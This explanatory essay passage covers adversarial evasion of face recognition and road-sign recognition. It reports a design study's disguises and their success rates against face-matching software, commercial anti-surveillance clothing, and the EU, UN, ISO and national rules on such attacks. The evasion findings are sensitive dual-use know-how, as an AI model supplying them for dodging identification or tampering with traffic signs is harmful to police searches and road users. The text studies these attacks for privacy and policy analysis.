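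With a public watchlist, the danger is that a wanted person will dodge recognition, since impersonating someone on the list would only attract the police. Petrelli, Dulake and colleagues (2026), in *Design-driven Deception of Face Recognition*, cite two British police trials that show how often these systems fail without any attack. In 2018, only 8 of 42 matches were correct. In 2022, on a sunny day in London, a newer system missed 11% of the people it was meant to find. It wrongly matched about one passer-by in 6,000 when the watchlist had 10,000 people, and one in 60,000 when it had 1,000.

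In Britain, a police officer has to check each match before anyone acts on it. The EU AI Act requires two people to confirm a remote identification, although EU or national law can exempt the police from this. Both rules protect people whom the software wrongly matches, but they don't help against dodging, because a successful disguise produces no match for anyone to check.

Failures in road-sign recognition can injure people. One altered sign can affect every passing car of a vulnerable model, whereas a pair of glasses works for one wearer at a time. An attentive driver can correct most errors, as McAfee's driver did by braking. A driverless car has no such backup, so a sticker that is only a nuisance in a car with a driver can be dangerous in a driverless one, even if both use the same camera.

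### Disguises tested on people walking past a camera

People filmed in a station usually have not agreed to face recognition, unlike people who use it to unlock their own phones. Petrelli and colleagues point out that those filmed cannot control the recording and may not know about it, so a disguise is their only protection. Most researchers who study dodging start from a known weakness in a network, but this team asked six professional product designers to imagine something wearable that would defeat face recognition.

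The designers proposed 120 ideas for disguises. In 2021 the researchers tested 50 of them on themselves, and 19 worked against every camera and network they tried. Masks that covered only the mouth and nose tip failed, as did most make-up. All the successful disguises hid the eyes and the bridge of the nose, so an ordinary medical mask may be a poor way to evade face recognition.

The team made seven disguises from these ideas. Three were snoods, thin fabric tubes pulled over the face and printed with blobs, lines or crosses. The other four were safety goggles, a pair of glasses that shines light at the camera, and two hats that shine light onto the face. The team added the goggles after a researcher could not unlock a phone while wearing a dusty pair. Nobody had computed any of the patterns to fool a network.

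In the main test, 39 volunteers walked towards a camera placed as it would be at a passport gate. The study grouped them as white (22), brown (9) and black (8). The software compared two frames per second with one good photo of each volunteer, then chose the person with the most matches across the whole video.

The best of 54 configurations of 2022 software recognised 18% of the white volunteers in the snood with lines. In 2024, the best newer software recognised 76% of them in the same videos. This seems to confirm that a software update can defeat a disguise, although the software was choosing among only 39 people. The team then expanded the database to 3,000 faces, closer to a real watchlist, and tested QMagFace, one of the best new networks. The table gives the share of volunteers it recognised.

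| Disguise | White, 39 faces in database | White, 3,000 faces | Brown, 3,000 faces | Black, 3,000 faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 95% | 100% | 88% |
| Glasses with lights on | 55% | 57% | 100% | 75% |
| Hat with white lights on | 32% | 24% | 89% | 75% |
| Snood with crosses | 95% | 68% | 75% | 75% |
| Snood with blobs | 71% | 30% | 75% | 38% |
| Snood with lines | 62% | 20% | 75% | 12% |
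| Safety goggles | 50% | 24% | 11% | 12% |

The larger database hardly affected undisguised faces but made the snoods and goggles much more effective for white volunteers. A half-hidden face can still match the right person's photo best among 39 candidates, but among 3,000 a stranger's photo is often a closer match. The improvement between 2022 and 2024 may therefore look larger than it would be in practice. The team did not test the older software on the larger database, so the size of the real improvement is unknown.

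The goggles had no pattern, yet they were among the best disguises in every group. This suggests that someone willing to cover their eyes does not need a computed pattern to dodge recognition. The effect of the prints on the snoods is less clear, because the study had no plain snood for comparison.

The groups were also small. Among the black volunteers, 12% is one person of eight. Petrelli and colleagues conclude that the lit hats made black volunteers easier to recognise, but their figures for the white-light hat do not support this. QMagFace recognised 75% of them with the lights on and 88% without a disguise, which is one person fewer with the lights on.

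All these figures come from the best conditions for the software, with good light and a camera at face height. In an earlier test with 14 volunteers, recognition was worse in a corridor with uneven light and in a hall with a camera near the ceiling. But commercial systems may do better than the free software in the study, which the team chose so that it could keep the videos private. The majority vote may also have helped the disguises, since a system that raises an alarm after one matching frame has more chances to recognise someone.

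A disguise can also shift suspicion to someone else. Across all its configurations, the software mistook white volunteers for one particular bearded man 55 times without disguises and about 950 times with them. There were ten times as many disguised videos, so the rate per video rose by a factor of about 1.7. During a live check, an officer could compare the wearer with the photo, but police searching recorded video weeks later might question the man whose face had matched.

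Under the standard in *Face De-Identification*, a face is protected only if it matches neither the wearer nor anyone else. Many dodging experiments count any wrong name as a success, so they do not test whether a face meets that standard.

### Clothing that is supposed to confuse cameras

Several small companies sell patterned clothing for the same purpose. Bluewin's *These clothes are meant to protect us from total surveillance* describes shirts from the Leipzig brand Urban Privacy, which start at 35 euros and carry dozens of printed faces to distract the software from the real one. The Italian brand Cap_able sells knitwear starting at 560 euros. Its designers optimised the patterns until common object detectors reported animals instead of a person. Mozilla Foundation's *Antisurveillance Fashion Privacy Review* found products priced from $8 for a medical mask to $770.

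In *This 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Confuses AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras*, Koebler (2026) describes how a shirt by the artist Simon Weckert defeated an object detector. The detector drew a box labelled "person" around Koebler on a screen. The box disappeared when he held the shirt in front of himself and came back when he took it away. Weckert designed the shirt in response to police cameras at Kottbusser Tor, a busy Berlin station. Such cameras can detect a person lying on the ground, and Weckert fears that this will send police to homeless people.

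The shirt hid Koebler from a demonstration camera, not from the police system. It also left his face uncovered, so a separate face detector could still have found and matched it. Hiding from the object detector may be enough for someone worried about automatic reports of loitering, but someone worried about being named needs to hide from the face detector instead.

In *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems* (2026), a post on his blog Schneier on Security, the security specialist Bruce Schneier calls such clothing mostly "security theater", meaning that it makes people feel safe without protecting them. He argues that nobody should trust the products without serious tests, and that even a tested pattern may fail when the software changes. His view is supported by the fact that many patterns transfer poorly from one network to another. A wearer also usually has no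 way to learn which network is behind a camera, or whether the clothing worked.

The fashion researcher Jennifer Bell agrees that the products lack proper tests but values them as a visible sign of resistance. According to Bluewin, the designers see their clothing more as protest than as protection, and the artist Adam Harvey, a pioneer of the field, regards technical camouflage as a stopgap. Protest and protection also conflict in practice, because a loud pattern that draws attention to its message makes the wearer easy for a human observer to follow. *Face De-Identification* treats suspicion, attention and legal trouble as drawbacks that help determine whether people can wear a disguise, even if it fools the software well.

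### Who gains when a disguise works

Police want to find suspects and missing people, and a disguise that hides a protester also hides a suspect. Sellers cannot restrict disguises to people with good reasons for using them. This argument against disguises is strongest when police use a short watchlist for serious cases. People who are not on the list have little to gain from a disguise, because the system has no stored photo of them to match.

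It is weaker when the database covers almost everyone. 404 Media's January 2026 report *The State of Anti-Surveillance Design* describes police tools, built on billions of photos from the web, that let an officer identify nearly anyone by pointing a phone at them, so every passer-by has something to protect. The report adds that the most effective gear may already be in people's wardrobes, which fits the results for the goggles.

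People on the street usually can't tell which of these systems a camera feeds, and the rules are changing. Germany amended its Federal Police Act on 10 July 2026 to allow real-time face recognition at stations in situations of particular risk, according to Bluewin. People who want privacy can also challenge such laws in court or at elections, and a successful challenge would also protect people who don't wear a disguise. But that takes years, and until then a scarf and sunglasses may be the only protection available.

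### What makers of these systems must do

Unusually for a binding law, the EU AI Act mentions adversarial examples by name. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to resist outsiders' attempts to change their outputs by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, technical measures must prevent, detect and respond to inputs designed to make a model make a mistake. The article sets no limit on how often an attack may succeed, so technical standards will have to supply the details.

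These duties have not started yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. The amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026, The National Law Review reported that month.

Article 15 will apply to a system that identifies people on a watchlist, but usually not to a phone's face unlock, because the list of high-risk uses excludes checks that only confirm a person's claimed identity. Cars come under separate vehicle rules, and the Act only requires the European Commission to take Article 15 into account when it writes new ones. The duty to resist adversarial examples therefore applies most directly to public identification systems, where the person wearing the pattern may be trying to protect their privacy.

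UN Regulation 155 covers car cybersecurity in the EU, Japan and many other countries. Manufacturers need a certified process for finding, testing and reducing risks throughout a vehicle's life. They must also monitor for new attacks and report to the approval authority at least once a year. The regulation lists manipulation of the information a sensor collects as a threat, but its example is a magnet held near a gearbox sensor, and it does not require a test with altered road signs. Because the annual reports go only to the authority, the public may not hear about an incident that a manufacturer knows of.

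ISO/IEC 30107, the international standard for liveness testing, defines a presentation attack as anything presented to the sensor in order to interfere with the system, so a live person in patterned glasses counts. Fitzsimmons and Czajka (2026), in *Intentional Electromagnetic Interference Attacks on Facial Recognition*, also list adversarial glasses among the objects used in presentation attacks. The earlier *Adversarial Light Projection Attacks* instead separated such glasses from photos and masks.

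Despite the broad definition, a certified product may not have been tested with the glasses, because testers choose which objects to present. They report results separately for each type, and a liveness check could stop every photo and silicone mask in its test and still accept the glasses. If, for example, it passes 95% of people wearing them and the face matcher accepts 20% of those as the target, the attack succeeds in 19% of attempts. The standard includes a measure for this combined rate, which is the more useful number for a bank, but only if someone has tested with the glasses.

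NIST's taxonomy gives developers and regulators a common vocabulary but creates no legal duties. It classifies adversarial glasses and stickers as evasion attacks because they target a trained model through its input, whereas poisoning attacks corrupt the training. It also sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. These distinctions help in assessing a manufacturer's security claim, because protection against an attacker who can't see the model's internals (black-box) may not hold against one who can (white-box).

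### What the wearer or the saboteur risks

Laws against tampering with signs apply whatever is printed on the sticker. In California, section 21464 of the Vehicle Code forbids attaching any material to an official traffic sign without authority, so McAfee's plain tape and a computed pattern are both illegal on a public road. A wilful violation that injures or kills someone can lead to imprisonment.

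Posters that create false signs are a harder case because they don't alter real signs. Section 21465 forbids displays in view of a highway that resemble an official sign or attempt to direct traffic. Most people surveyed saw no real sign in DiffSign's pictures, so a defendant could argue that such a poster does not resemble one. The ban on attempting to direct traffic seems to fit better, but a prosecutor would have to show that the picture was meant for cars.

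Germany's federal Assembly Act, which applies in states without their own assembly law, forbids people at outdoor demonstrations from dressing in a way that is both suited to and intended for preventing identification. A snood pulled over the face to avoid the cameras would clearly break this rule. It is less clear whether patterned glasses would, because an officer could still recognise the wearer and the Act does not distinguish between identification by a person and by software. Away from demonstrations, Germany has no general ban on covering the face, so a traveller can usually walk past a station camera in a snood. However, the road traffic code forbids people from covering their faces so much that they are unrecognisable while driving.
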